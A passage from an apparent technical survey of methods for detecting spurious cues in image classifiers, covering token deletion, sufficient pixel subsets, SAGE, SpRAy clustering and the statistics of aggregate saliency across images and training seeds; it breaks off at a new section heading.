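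All of these are shares of CLIP's errors, so they leave out correct predictions that also relied on the background. The researchers give the example of a water ouzel that CLIP identified from the surrounding water. The shares therefore describe why CLIP fails, not how often it uses the background.

### Removing one token at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) include correct predictions and do not group patches. A vision transformer receives its patches as a list of tokens and can also run on a shorter list. The researchers therefore delete one token at a time, run the model again and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. An image with 196 tokens takes 197 runs, including one with all tokens present, and the method needs no fill value.

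They then compare the tokens inside a hand-drawn box around the object with those outside it. If $z_i$ is the fall after deleting token $i$, their two measures are

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of } z_i \text{ outside the box}}{\text{mean of } z_i \text{ inside the box}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest } z_i \text{ outside the box}}{\text{largest } z_i \text{ inside the box}}$$

Kang and colleagues take a Token Spuriosity Index (TSI) above 1 as a sign that the model relies on a spurious cue. On photographs with watermarks, for example, M-TSI could be high because the most influential tokens lay on the text.

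They applied this to three models with the same architecture but different training. They used 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three models classified correctly, having excluded those in which the box covered more than 160 tokens. The average M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained on labelled images. For the other two, which had first learned from unlabelled images, it was 0.35 (DINO) and 0.68 (MAE). Since the photographs and the architecture were the same, the training method probably affects which parts of an image a model uses as evidence.

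Comparisons between classes are less reliable, because M-TSI depends on the size of the box. If the influence of every token were random, the chance that the most influential token lies outside the box would equal the share of tokens outside it. With 196 tokens in total, that share is 90% for a box of 20 tokens and 29% for a box of 140. A small object can therefore have an M-TSI above 1 even if the model has no preference for the background.

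This may help to explain why space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls had the highest averages in all three models. The box around a space bar also leaves out the rest of the keyboard, which is a reasonable cue. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a box is only a proxy for the relevant features, but they recommend M-TSI and consider it more effective for small objects. In the model trained on labels, the smallest objects seem to have a bigger problem than the largest when measured by M-TSI (0.88 against 0.51), but a smaller one when measured by A-TSI (0.37 against 0.64).

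The effects of single tokens are also small. In the same model, removing the most influential token lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.06 on average. Removing the top 20 lowered it by 0.20, so a statistic based on one token at a time reflects only a small part of the evidence.

As a check, the researchers added noise either to the object or to everything else and compared the resulting drops in confidence. This test and the TSI measures agreed on whether a photograph showed a spurious cue in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the model and the measure. Two unrelated tests that each found no spurious cue in 75% of photographs would agree 62.5% of the time by chance. Kang and colleagues note that they have not tested the method on images with known spurious cues. Planting a shortcut would make such a test possible.

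### What is left when the rest is gone

Researchers can also remove as much of an image as possible while keeping the model's prediction. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) call the remaining pixels a sufficient input subset. This is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model's score for the class at or above a threshold $\tau$ when an average value replaces all the other pixels.

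Checking every set of pixels is impossible, so they use a simpler search:

1. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
2. Start again from a fully masked image and restore pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored pixels form a sufficient subset.
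3. Mask that subset in the original image and repeat the search on the other pixels, until what remains can no longer reach $\tau$.

The search in step 1 continues after the prediction fails, because the score can recover when only a few pixels are left.

This procedure can find redundant regions that a standard occlusion map misses. Suppose a model's score is $\max(a, b)$, with $a = b = 1$ and $\tau = 0.7$. Masking $a$ first leaves the score at 1, and masking $b$ then reduces it to 0. Restoring $b$ brings the score back to 1, which is above $\tau$, so $b$ is a sufficient subset. If $b$ is instead masked in the original image, $a$ still gives a score of 1, so $a$ is a second sufficient subset. For a model whose score is $\min(a, b)$, neither region is sufficient alone, so the search returns a single subset containing both.

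The number of runs grows quickly with the size of the image. Masking $p$ pixels one by one takes $p + (p-1) + \dots + 1 = p(p+1)/2$ runs, which is 307,720 for a 28 by 28 digit and about 1.26 billion for a 224 by 224 photograph.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues collected the subsets for handwritten fours from two networks with similar accuracy. The convolutional network's subsets were mostly short, connected strokes, while those from a simpler multilayer perceptron were pixels spread over the whole digit. The subsets from one network were usually not enough for the other. The researchers infer that the convolutional network would more easily mistake another character for a four if the two shared a stroke.

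In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. For test images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the sufficient subsets contained less than 5% of the 1,024 pixels on average. These scattered pixels look meaningless to people.

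The researchers then kept 5% of the pixels in every image and masked the rest. The networks classified these images as accurately as the full photographs, and with slightly more confidence. One network classified its own pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network that differed only in its random starting values reached 25.8% on the same subsets. The subsets are therefore much better evidence about one particular network than about CIFAR-10 classifiers in general.

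However, new networks trained only on such subsets lost little accuracy when tested on pixel subsets of the test images. Carter, Jain and colleagues conclude that the sparse pixels contain real statistical patterns in the benchmark, not just quirks of one network. Alternatively, the positions of the pixels may reveal the class. The search chose pixels to support the original network's prediction, which was usually correct, so a new network could learn which arrangements go with which class. Training a network on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted white, would test this.

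The researchers also mapped how often the search kept each position across the test set. For one network, the kept pixels were concentrated along the bottom border. This came from how the search handled ties between equally unimportant pixels, though it looked like a shortcut. The researchers found a similar concentration at the borders of ImageNet photographs, which they treat as a real property of the data.

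Finding a sufficient subset also differs from measuring a flip rate. Pixels that are enough on their own to produce the class may be redundant in the full photograph, so removing them may not change the class.

### Measuring the effect on accuracy

All the statistics so far measure how a part affects the model's output. SAGE, or Shapley additive global importance, instead measures how much a feature improves the model's predictions. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines it using the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct answer.

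Let $f_S$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $\ell$ be the loss. The value of the set is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer and $f_\varnothing$ is the prediction with no features known. How much a feature adds depends on which others are already present, so SAGE averages its contribution over all possible sets. With $d$ features, the value for feature $i$ is

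$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The values of all the features add up to the total reduction in loss.

SAGE can differ from an average of local explanations. Suppose, for example, that a model uses only whether a picture has a watermark, and gives a probability of "horse" of 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it does not. Half the pictures have a watermark, so without this information the prediction is 0.5. The watermark feature therefore shifts the output by 0.3, up or down, in every picture. Under squared error, the prediction of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25. Using the watermark reduces the loss to 0.04 when it points to the right class and raises it to 0.64 when it points to the wrong one.

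| Pictures in which the watermark points to the right class | Mean absolute shift in the output | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.30 | −0.09 |

The model and the average size of local explanations of its output are the same in each row, but the watermark goes from very useful to harmful. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE equals an average of local Shapley values if those values explain the loss for each image instead of the output.

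A shortcut that works on the test images will therefore have a high SAGE value, just like a legitimate feature. Recalculating the values on images where the watermark is not associated with the class would reveal the difference. A flip rate or mean drop is a more direct measure if the only question is whether the model responds to the watermark.

SAGE also treats redundant features differently from methods that remove one at a time. If two features always have the same value and together reduce the loss by $V$, removing either one alone doesn't increase the loss, but SAGE gives each feature $V/2$. The exact form of SAGE does this even if the model uses only one of them, because the missing value can be inferred from the other feature. The practical algorithm ignores the known features when it fills in missing ones. Covert and colleagues explain that this makes the values reflect the information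 in each feature less and how the model works more.

SAGE requires every input to have the same features. This is straightforward for a table of medical measurements, but less so for photographs. Pixel coordinates have the same problem as in a mean map, and named parts would require a rule for images in which a part is missing. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because 20 parts have more than a million possible combinations. The algorithm therefore samples combinations at random, and halving the standard error takes about four times as many samples.

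*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of related methods, cautions that Shapley values are not automatically suitable for choosing which features to keep in a smaller model. Suppose two duplicate features together reduce the loss by 1.0, and a third, unrelated feature reduces it by 0.4 whatever else is known. The SAGE values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Keeping the two top-ranked features, which are the duplicates, would reduce the loss by 1.0, compared with 1.4 for one duplicate and the third feature.

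## Grouping maps instead of averaging them

If a model uses different evidence for different images, the average of its maps may not describe any of them. Suppose that covering position $p$ lowers the score by 1 in half of the images and has no effect in the rest, and that the same is true of position $q$. Two very different models fit this description:

| | Drops at $p$ and $q$ in one half of the images | Drops at $p$ and $q$ in the other half | Mean at each position | Standard deviation at each position |
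|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model A uses both positions together or neither, while model B always uses exactly one. Their mean and standard deviation maps are identical because both statistics treat each position separately. Grouping similar maps would distinguish the models.

Grouping also doesn't require naming the possible cues in advance. Hinns and Martens had to include the word "watermark" in their prompt for a watermark to show up in their tables. With grouping, images that share a cue nobody suspects can still end up together, as long as their maps resemble each other.

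### Spectral Relevance Analysis

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the best-known method of this kind. It groups the saliency maps of one class by similarity, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of hundreds of maps.

The method starts with a map for every image of the class. The original version makes these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), then shrinks each one to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the values in each cell. This makes maps of differently shaped photographs comparable and speeds up the later steps. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 led to the same qualitative results.

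The next step is to build a similarity graph, a network in which each map is a point and links join similar maps. One way to set the strength of a link is the Gaussian kernel, which converts the distance between two maps into a similarity between 0 and 1. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two maps, written as lists of numbers, then

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two maps at a distance of $\sigma$ have a similarity of 0.61, and two at $3\sigma$ have a similarity of 0.01. Delzer and Bender describe this version, but Lapuschkin and colleagues used a simpler rule in their experiments. They set the link to 1 if either map is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ maps. With the natural logarithm, that means about 5 neighbours for 100 maps.

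The method then looks for sets of maps with many links inside the set and few to the outside. For this it uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Let $W$ be the table of all link strengths, and let $D$ be a table with each map's total link strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is

$$L = D - W$$

To see why this helps, give each map $i$ a number $y_i$. The Laplacian measures how much these numbers differ between linked maps:

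$$y^\top L\, y = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2$$

The result is zero if linked maps always have the same number. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, the result is still zero when every map in one group has the number 1 and every map in the other has the number 5. Each separate group adds one independent choice of number, and each choice corresponds to a zero eigenvalue of $L$, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

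Real groups usually have some links between them. Suppose there are four maps, with a link of strength 1 between maps 1 and 2 and another between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still points to two groups. This jump is called an eigengap. (The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$ so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.)

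Each eigenvalue comes with an eigenvector, a list with one number per map. In the example with the weak link, the second eigenvector is proportional to 1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1, so the signs separate maps 1 and 2 from maps 3 and 4. An ordinary clustering algorithm can use these numbers to assign every map to a group. Someone then has to look at the maps and photographs in each group to work out what they have in common.

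### What occlusion maps would change

Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that other saliency methods can supply the maps. Occlusion maps would hardly need shrinking, since a 13 by 13 grid is already coarser than theirs, but they would take much longer to compute. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per image, while the occlusion map in the earlier example takes 170 runs of the classifier, or 170,000 for 1,000 images.

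A more serious problem is that redundant evidence can leave an occlusion map almost blank. Nearly blank maps resemble each other whatever the cause, so they would tend to form one group, which could contain images for which the model uses quite different evidence. LRP avoids completely blank maps for images with a high score, because its pixel values add up to the score.

Rescaling each occlusion map before grouping would not solve this, because it would amplify the small random differences in the nearly blank maps until they were as large as the real peaks in the others. It seems safer to set nearly blank maps aside and test those images by covering several regions at once.

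### Four strategies for recognising a horse

The researchers applied SpRAy to two classifiers of PASCAL VOC photographs. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small local patterns in the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

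Their maps were very different. Those of the Fisher vector model formed four groups, in which the model relied on:

- the horse, usually with its rider
- a source tag in portrait-format photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding
- a source tag in landscape-format photographs

The tagged photographs, about a fifth of the total, come from the same online collection of horse pictures. The deep network's maps and the photographs each formed a single group when the researchers clustered them directly. This suggests that the four groups reflect how the Fisher vector model works, not just differences between the pictures.

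When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer detected the horse, although the rest of its heatmap stayed the same. The deep network's output hardly changed. The Ferrari test described earlier, in which adding a tag changed the label from "car" to "horse", used the Fisher vector model as well. The researchers also compared horse photographs with and without the tag across the test set. The Fisher vector model detected the horse in a considerably larger share of the tagged photographs, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

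These tests are strong evidence that the Fisher vector model uses the tag, but the researchers had found this by inspecting heatmaps before they used SpRAy. The model's mean map for horses also showed high values at the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the tag usually is. In this case, grouping mainly served to list the affected images and separate the tag from the other strategies.

The hurdles are an example of why that separation is useful. Both models found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector model's maps highlight the hurdles themselves. The network's maps highlight the horse and the rider's knees. Horses jumping a hurdle often face the camera, and the network seems to recognise them easily in that pose. Someone who compared only the shares of horses found might conclude that both models use hurdles as evidence.

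### The padding around aeroplanes

The aeroplane result is better evidence that grouping can reveal something new, because the researchers had missed the cue when they inspected heatmaps by hand. The eigenvalues for the deep network's aeroplane maps had unusually large gaps, which led the researchers to a small group of maps with high values along the top and bottom borders.

The cause was the padding that made the photographs square. It repeated the pixels at the edges, which added smooth blue bands above and below a plane in a clear sky.

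To test whether the bands mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried other ways of making the images square. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score for aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue bands lowered it less than cropping or bands of a random colour did. In photographs without aeroplanes, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score. Bands at the top and bottom had a larger effect than bands at the sides, as expected if the network had learned the cue from pictures of the sky.

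Most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures lay on the planes, so the padding was not the network's main evidence. The aeroplane photographs also formed groups when the researchers clustered the pictures instead of the maps, with planes in a blue sky in one group and planes on the ground in another. Maps can therefore group together partly because the photographs are similar. Someone had to look at the maps in the group before the borders became a plausible cue, which the padding tests then confirmed.

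### Ranking classes automatically

Inspecting eigenvalues by eye is manageable for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore extends SpRAy with a score that ranks classes by how clearly their maps separate into groups, so that people can start with the highest-ranked classes.

The score compares the spread within groups to the distance between them. Let $x$ be the position of one map in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors, $\mu_k$ the mean position of group $k$, and $\mu$ the mean of all maps. The two quantities are

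$$S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{x \in \text{group } k} (x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

With one coordinate, the spread within groups and the spread between them are sums of squares. If one group has the values 1, 2 and 3 and another has 9, 10 and 11, the spread within groups is 4 and the spread between them is 32, a ratio of 8. Moving the second group to 3, 4 and 5 reduces the ratio to 0.5. With several coordinates, Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate the groups and calculates a separability score $R$.

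The score depends on how many groups the clustering algorithm makes, and nobody knows the right number in advance. Anders and colleagues therefore cluster the maps of each class in several ways and average the results. If $\mathbb{K}$ is the set of clusterings, the score for the class is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

In the formula for $S^{(b)}$, each group counts once, regardless of its size. Suppose two groups are 10 units apart. If each contains 50 maps, the spread between them is 25 + 25 = 50. If one contains 95 maps and the other 5, the overall mean lies close to the large group, and the spread is 0.25 + 90.25 = 90.5. Small groups can therefore raise the spread, which should help bring rare shortcuts to the top of the list, but a few mislabelled photographs could raise it too.

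A high score is a reason to inspect a class, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Fire engines photographed from the front and from the side could form two well-separated groups even if the model recognised both correctly. A model that does use a shortcut can still get a low score if it uses the same one in every image, because the maps then form a single group. The Fisher vector model came close to this with boats, which it recognised by the water in almost every photograph. A shortcut that common is easy to find by hand because it appears in nearly every map.

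### One watermark in four corners

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it has the same weakness as averaging by position: it treats one watermark in four corners as four different patterns. In the example of 100 horses, 20 photographs have a source tag, with five tags in each corner. The distances between the individual maps are as follows:

| Pair of maps | Distance |
|---|---|
| Tags in the same corner | 0 |
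| One with a tag, one without | 0.80 |
| Tags in different corners | 1.13 |

A map with a tag is closer to a map without one than to a map with the same tag in another corner. If we link each map to its five nearest neighbours, a tagged map links to the other four maps with a tag in the same corner and to one untagged map, but to none of the 15 maps with tags in other corners.

Using fewer groups does not put all the tagged maps together. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the maps and the centres of their groups. With two groups, separating all 20 tagged maps from the 80 untagged ones gives a total of 9.6. Separating just one corner's five maps from the other 95 gives a lower total, 9.1, but leaves the other 15 tagged maps grouped with those of the untagged horses.

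This is still better than the mean map. Someone who opened the four small groups would see a tag in every photograph and could easily combine the groups. Within each group, the average value at the tag is the full 0.8. The method fails when the positions vary more widely. If each of the 20 tags were in a different place, no two tagged maps would resemble each other, so they would not form groups.

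The PASCAL VOC results contain a mild case of the problem. The tag produced separate groups for portrait and landscape photographs, probably because resizing both formats to the same square grid changes the tag's position and shape. The split did little harm because each group was large enough to notice and the tag was easy to recognise in both.

Separate groups are sometimes correct, however. The Fisher vector model divides the picture into areas and summarizes each one separately. A tag in the bottom left and a tag in the top right are then different inputs to its linear classifier, which could learn to use one and ignore the other. Such a model may therefore use a different strategy for each of the four corners.

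### Grouping values from deeper layers

One way around the position problem is to group values from a deeper layer of the network. LRP already provides relevance values for every layer. Each channel in a convolutional layer is the feature map of one learned filter, so a tag should activate much the same channels in any corner. If $R_{c,u}$ is the relevance of channel $c$ at position $u$, adding up over all positions gives one number per channel:

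$$r_c = \sum_u R_{c,u}$$

Suppose one channel responds only to tags and another only to horses' heads, with the same values as before. The 20 tagged photographs then all have the values 0.8 and 0.3, and the other 80 have 0 and 0.3, so the tagged photographs form one group regardless of which corner the tag is in. Without the sum over positions, tags in different corners would still be separated, because most deeper layers also have a grid, though a coarser one.

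Delzer and Bender recommend deeper layers for another reason, which is that some cues occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of tissue under a microscope. A pixel heatmap cannot separate these cues, but deeper layers may represent them in different channels. They also tried averaging within channels, but did not test a shortcut that moved around the image, so the reply to the position objection is plausible but not confirmed by their tests.

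Deeper layers have drawbacks too. Real networks often spread one cue over many channels and use one channel for several cues. Relevance in a deep layer is also hard to show as a heatmap people can understand, so they have to work out what a group has in common from the photographs alone. The method also needs access to the network's internals, so it loses the main practical advantage of occlusion.

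Lapuschkin and colleagues also mention the Fourier transform, which describes a map by its frequencies. The strength of each frequency stays the same when a whole pattern shifts, apart from effects at the edges. But in the horse example the tag moves while the head stays in the centre, so the maps would still differ. Grouping the images by their values for named parts would remove the effect of position entirely, but someone would again have to name the watermark first.

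### Finding ten images among five hundred

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on data where they knew which images had which cue. They trained small networks on two-class problems in which a shortcut cue correlated with the class, then tried to sort the images of each class by that cue. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images, 500 per class. In the symmetric version, the cue pointed to the right class in 490 images of each class and to the wrong one in 10. In the asymmetric version, one class had 250 images with each value of the cue, and the other had 490 with one value and 10 with the other.

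The simplest dataset, Squares, contains artificial pictures of a small red square. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the smile dataset, the shortcut is how bold the watermark is. The other two datasets with groups of ten are Camelyon17 and a set of celebrity photographs. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue, and the colour of an image indicates which hospital it came from. In the celebrity photographs, gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair.

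The paper gives the size of each group that SpRAy produced and the percentage of its images that belonged there. The counts below follow from those figures:

| Dataset and class | Images in the true small group | Images SpRAy placed in it | Correctly placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark squares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright squares | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright squares | 10 | 9 | 9 |
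| Smiles, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiles, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The method recovered the groups almost perfectly for Squares. Only 6 of the 30 images (20%) in its group of unsmiling faces belong there, but those 6 are more than half of the true group, and 30 images chosen at random from the 500 would include fewer than one member of it on average. The group is therefore useful for finding examples of the rare combination, but not for labeling every image correctly.

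The researchers found no usable groups for blond hair in either version, for the asymmetric smile data, or for healthy tissue in the symmetric version of Camelyon17. Gender is a cue made up of many features, such as hairstyle, make-up and the shape of the chin, so its maps probably have less in common than those for a bright background.

Delzer and Bender blame complex cues and very small groups for the failures, but group size cannot explain all of them. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy class had 250 images from each hospital, yet SpRAy placed only about 67% of them correctly, when guessing would give 50%. In the cancer class of the same dataset, it found 9 of the 10 rare images. The boldness of the watermark in the smile data also varied continuously, so there was no natural boundary between the groups, unlike in PASCAL VOC, where a photograph either had a tag or did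 not.

They also used a real medical dataset of ovarian follicles, in which size is a shortcut to the stage of development. SpRAy gave about 88% of the images the correct size label, which is only a modest improvement, since giving every image the more common label for its class would get about 82% right. The group sizes in the results also differ from those in the paper's description of the dataset, which lists 459 large growing follicles where the results list 660.

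The researchers doubt that someone who did not know about the shortcut could reproduce these results, and they are probably right. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew boundaries around the groups by hand. They also tried many settings, of which the choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer worked better than a deep one for Squares, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers.

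In another respect, the test may be too harsh. In the healthy class of the symmetric Camelyon17 data, SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covers part of a few pictures and happened to appear only in that class. For blond hair, the groups often followed the background colour. Delzer and Bender count these groupings as failures because they were looking for other cues, but someone searching for unknown shortcuts would want to find an unexpected cue that is associated with the class. They did not test whether the networks' predictions depended on the bar or the background.

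Imperfect groups can also be good enough for correcting a model. On the symmetric smile data, the uncorrected network had an average accuracy of 51.3% over the four combinations of class and watermark. Removing the direction in the network's internal features that represents the shortcut raised the average to 65.9% with the true labels and 64.6% with SpRAy's. Retraining the network to be less sensitive to that direction raised it to 68.7% with the true labels but only 57.0% with SpRAy's. The paper attributes this gap mainly to wrong labels in the validation set, which had only two images in each small group and led to the choice of a poor version of the model. It reports no known, widely applicable alternative to SpRAy for finding such groups, apart from labelling images by hand.

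## Telling a real pattern from noise

Every statistic described so far comes from a limited set of images, and usually from a single trained model. A segment can rank first by chance, because of which images were sampled or how one training run went. Before treating a difference between two regions or two models as a finding, researchers need to know how much it would vary with other images and, for some claims, with another trained model.

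### Counting images, not pixels

A hundred occlusion maps on a 13 by 13 grid contain 16,900 values, but the sample size for a claim about new images is 100. The values within one map are related because neighbouring patches overlap and all come from the same photograph. Treating each value as a separate observation makes chance differences look much more reliable than they are.

Comparisons between whole maps have the same problem. Suppose two mean maps have a correlation of 0.2 across regions. A standard test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the maps were unrelated. The p-value is 0.11 with 64 regions but 0.001 with 256, even though the number of images is the same. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology*, a study that compares brain maps, rejects ordinary p-values partly because the number of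 observations is rather arbitrary and can be a few brain areas or thousands of voxels.

Even whole images may not be independent. Ten scans of one patient or ten frames of one video tell you less than ten unrelated images. If each patient contributes $m$ images, and results from the same patient have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ images are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

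independent ones. With 400 scans from 40 patients and $r = 0.5$, this comes to 73.

The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate the uncertainty of almost any aggregate saliency statistic. It draws a new sample of images from the original one, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. If patients contribute several scans each, the bootstrap should draw patients instead of individual scans and include all the scans from each patient drawn.

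### How many images are enough

The standard error of a flip rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent images is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate is 0.2, 400 images give a standard error of 0.02, so about 95% of such samples would give a rate between 0.16 and 0.24. The next table adds the cost of a full occlusion map for each image, at 170 runs of the classifier:

| Images | Standard error | Runs of the classifier |
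|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 17,000 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 68,000 |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 272,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.0018 | 8,500,000 |

Using all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set takes 125 times as much computation as using 400, but reduces the standard error only by a factor of about 11. A random sample of a few hundred is usually enough for a common cue.

Evidence about a rare cue depends on how many images contain it. If a watermark appears in 5% of a collection, finding 400 examples means searching about 8,000 images. Measuring its effect then takes little compute, because covering one named part requires two runs per image, or 800 in total.

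Many published rankings rest on far fewer images. In the Counterfactual Frequency table for horses and zebras, "watermark" ranks narrowly above "banner", but that order may depend on as few as 21 images with a banner. The standard error for "banner" would then be about 9 percentage points, which is too large to tell which of the two should rank higher.

Testing two models on the same images gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate samples. Suppose that removing a part changes 80 of 400 predictions in one model and 104 of 400 in another, for flip rates of 0.20 and 0.26. With separate samples, the difference of 0.06 would have a standard error of 0.030, making it barely significant at the 5% level. But if both models were tested on the same images and 76 predictions changed in both, then 4 changed only in the first model and 28 only in the second. The standard error falls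 to 0.014, and the difference is more than four times that.

### Testing many regions

If a model ignores all 169 positions of an occlusion grid and someone tests each position at the 5% level, about eight will look significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0003 here. The Holm correction is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/169, the next with 0.05/168, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

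Named parts reduce the number of tests, but not always by much, since twelve segments still form 66 pairs. Hinns and Martens therefore combined paired Wilcoxon tests with the Holm correction in their Segment Attribution Tables. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* uses another option, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, for brain data. This procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, no matter how the tests depend on each other, so it suits occlusion maps, whose neighbouring values are far from independent.

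No correction accounts for choices researchers make after seeing the results, such as picking the scaling or threshold that makes a corner stand out. It is safer to find the pattern in one half of the images and test it in the other half.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 50,000 images per model, flip rates of 0.20 and 0.21 differ by almost four standard errors, but few people would choose one model over the other because of that difference.

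### Another seed, another model

A random seed typically determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images, so training again on the same data with a different seed produces a different model.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied how much this changes explanations. They repeatedly trained one type of network to recognise edema in chest X-rays, and its accuracy stayed close to 75%. They then trained a simple classifier to look at a saliency map and tell which of two networks it came from. If the classifier is right in a share $M$ of cases, the consistency of the pair is

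$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Consistency is scored from 0, for perfect identification, to 1, for guessing. The X-ray networks averaged 0.33, which means the right network was identified about 83% of the time. On handwritten digits, single neural networks scored below 0.1, while support vector machines, an older type of model, scored 0.94.

A small but systematic difference at a few pixels is enough to identify a network, even if both maps highlight the same part of the lung, so 0.33 does not mean that the networks share a third of their evidence. The researchers describe $M$ as training accuracy, which a classifier with thousands of inputs can inflate by memorising examples. They had also tried ordinary significance tests on the digit networks, but every comparison of different networks gave a p-value that rounded to zero, which showed that the explanations differed but not by how much.

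In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and used four saliency methods, including occlusion. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between seeds. But for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the most accurate networks predicted different classes. This count includes images where only one network differed from the rest, which is more likely with so many networks. Even when two networks predicted the same class, their most important pixels could differ. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting an average map over several models, along with either its spread or how often each feature ranks among the most important.

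Some aggregate findings are more stable across random seeds than others. *CASE*, a 2025 paper on class-specific explanations, ranked saliency methods by how much their maps differed between classes, and the ranking stayed consistent over five seeds of one network. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers with three seeds on the same data. In one configuration, by contrast, the three seeds produced all three patterns the paper distinguishes, which it calls aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability.

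Whether this matters depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to audit the model it uses needs only that model. But a claim that a training method makes networks rely less on the background needs several networks, because the difference between two of them could be due to their seeds. If the true flip rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $K$ models, each tested on its own $n$ images, has a standard error of about

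$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Kn}}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, one model tested on 400 images gives a standard error of 0.054. Testing that model on 50,000 images lowers this only to 0.050, while testing five models on 400 images each lowers it to 0.024. The occlusion maps take 340,000 runs for the five models and 8.5 million for the one model on 50,000 images, but using five models also means training them.

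*The MultiBERTs* (2021), a paper on language models, proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty due to both the training seeds and the limited test data. The same idea would work for saliency statistics.

### Why a comparison model helps

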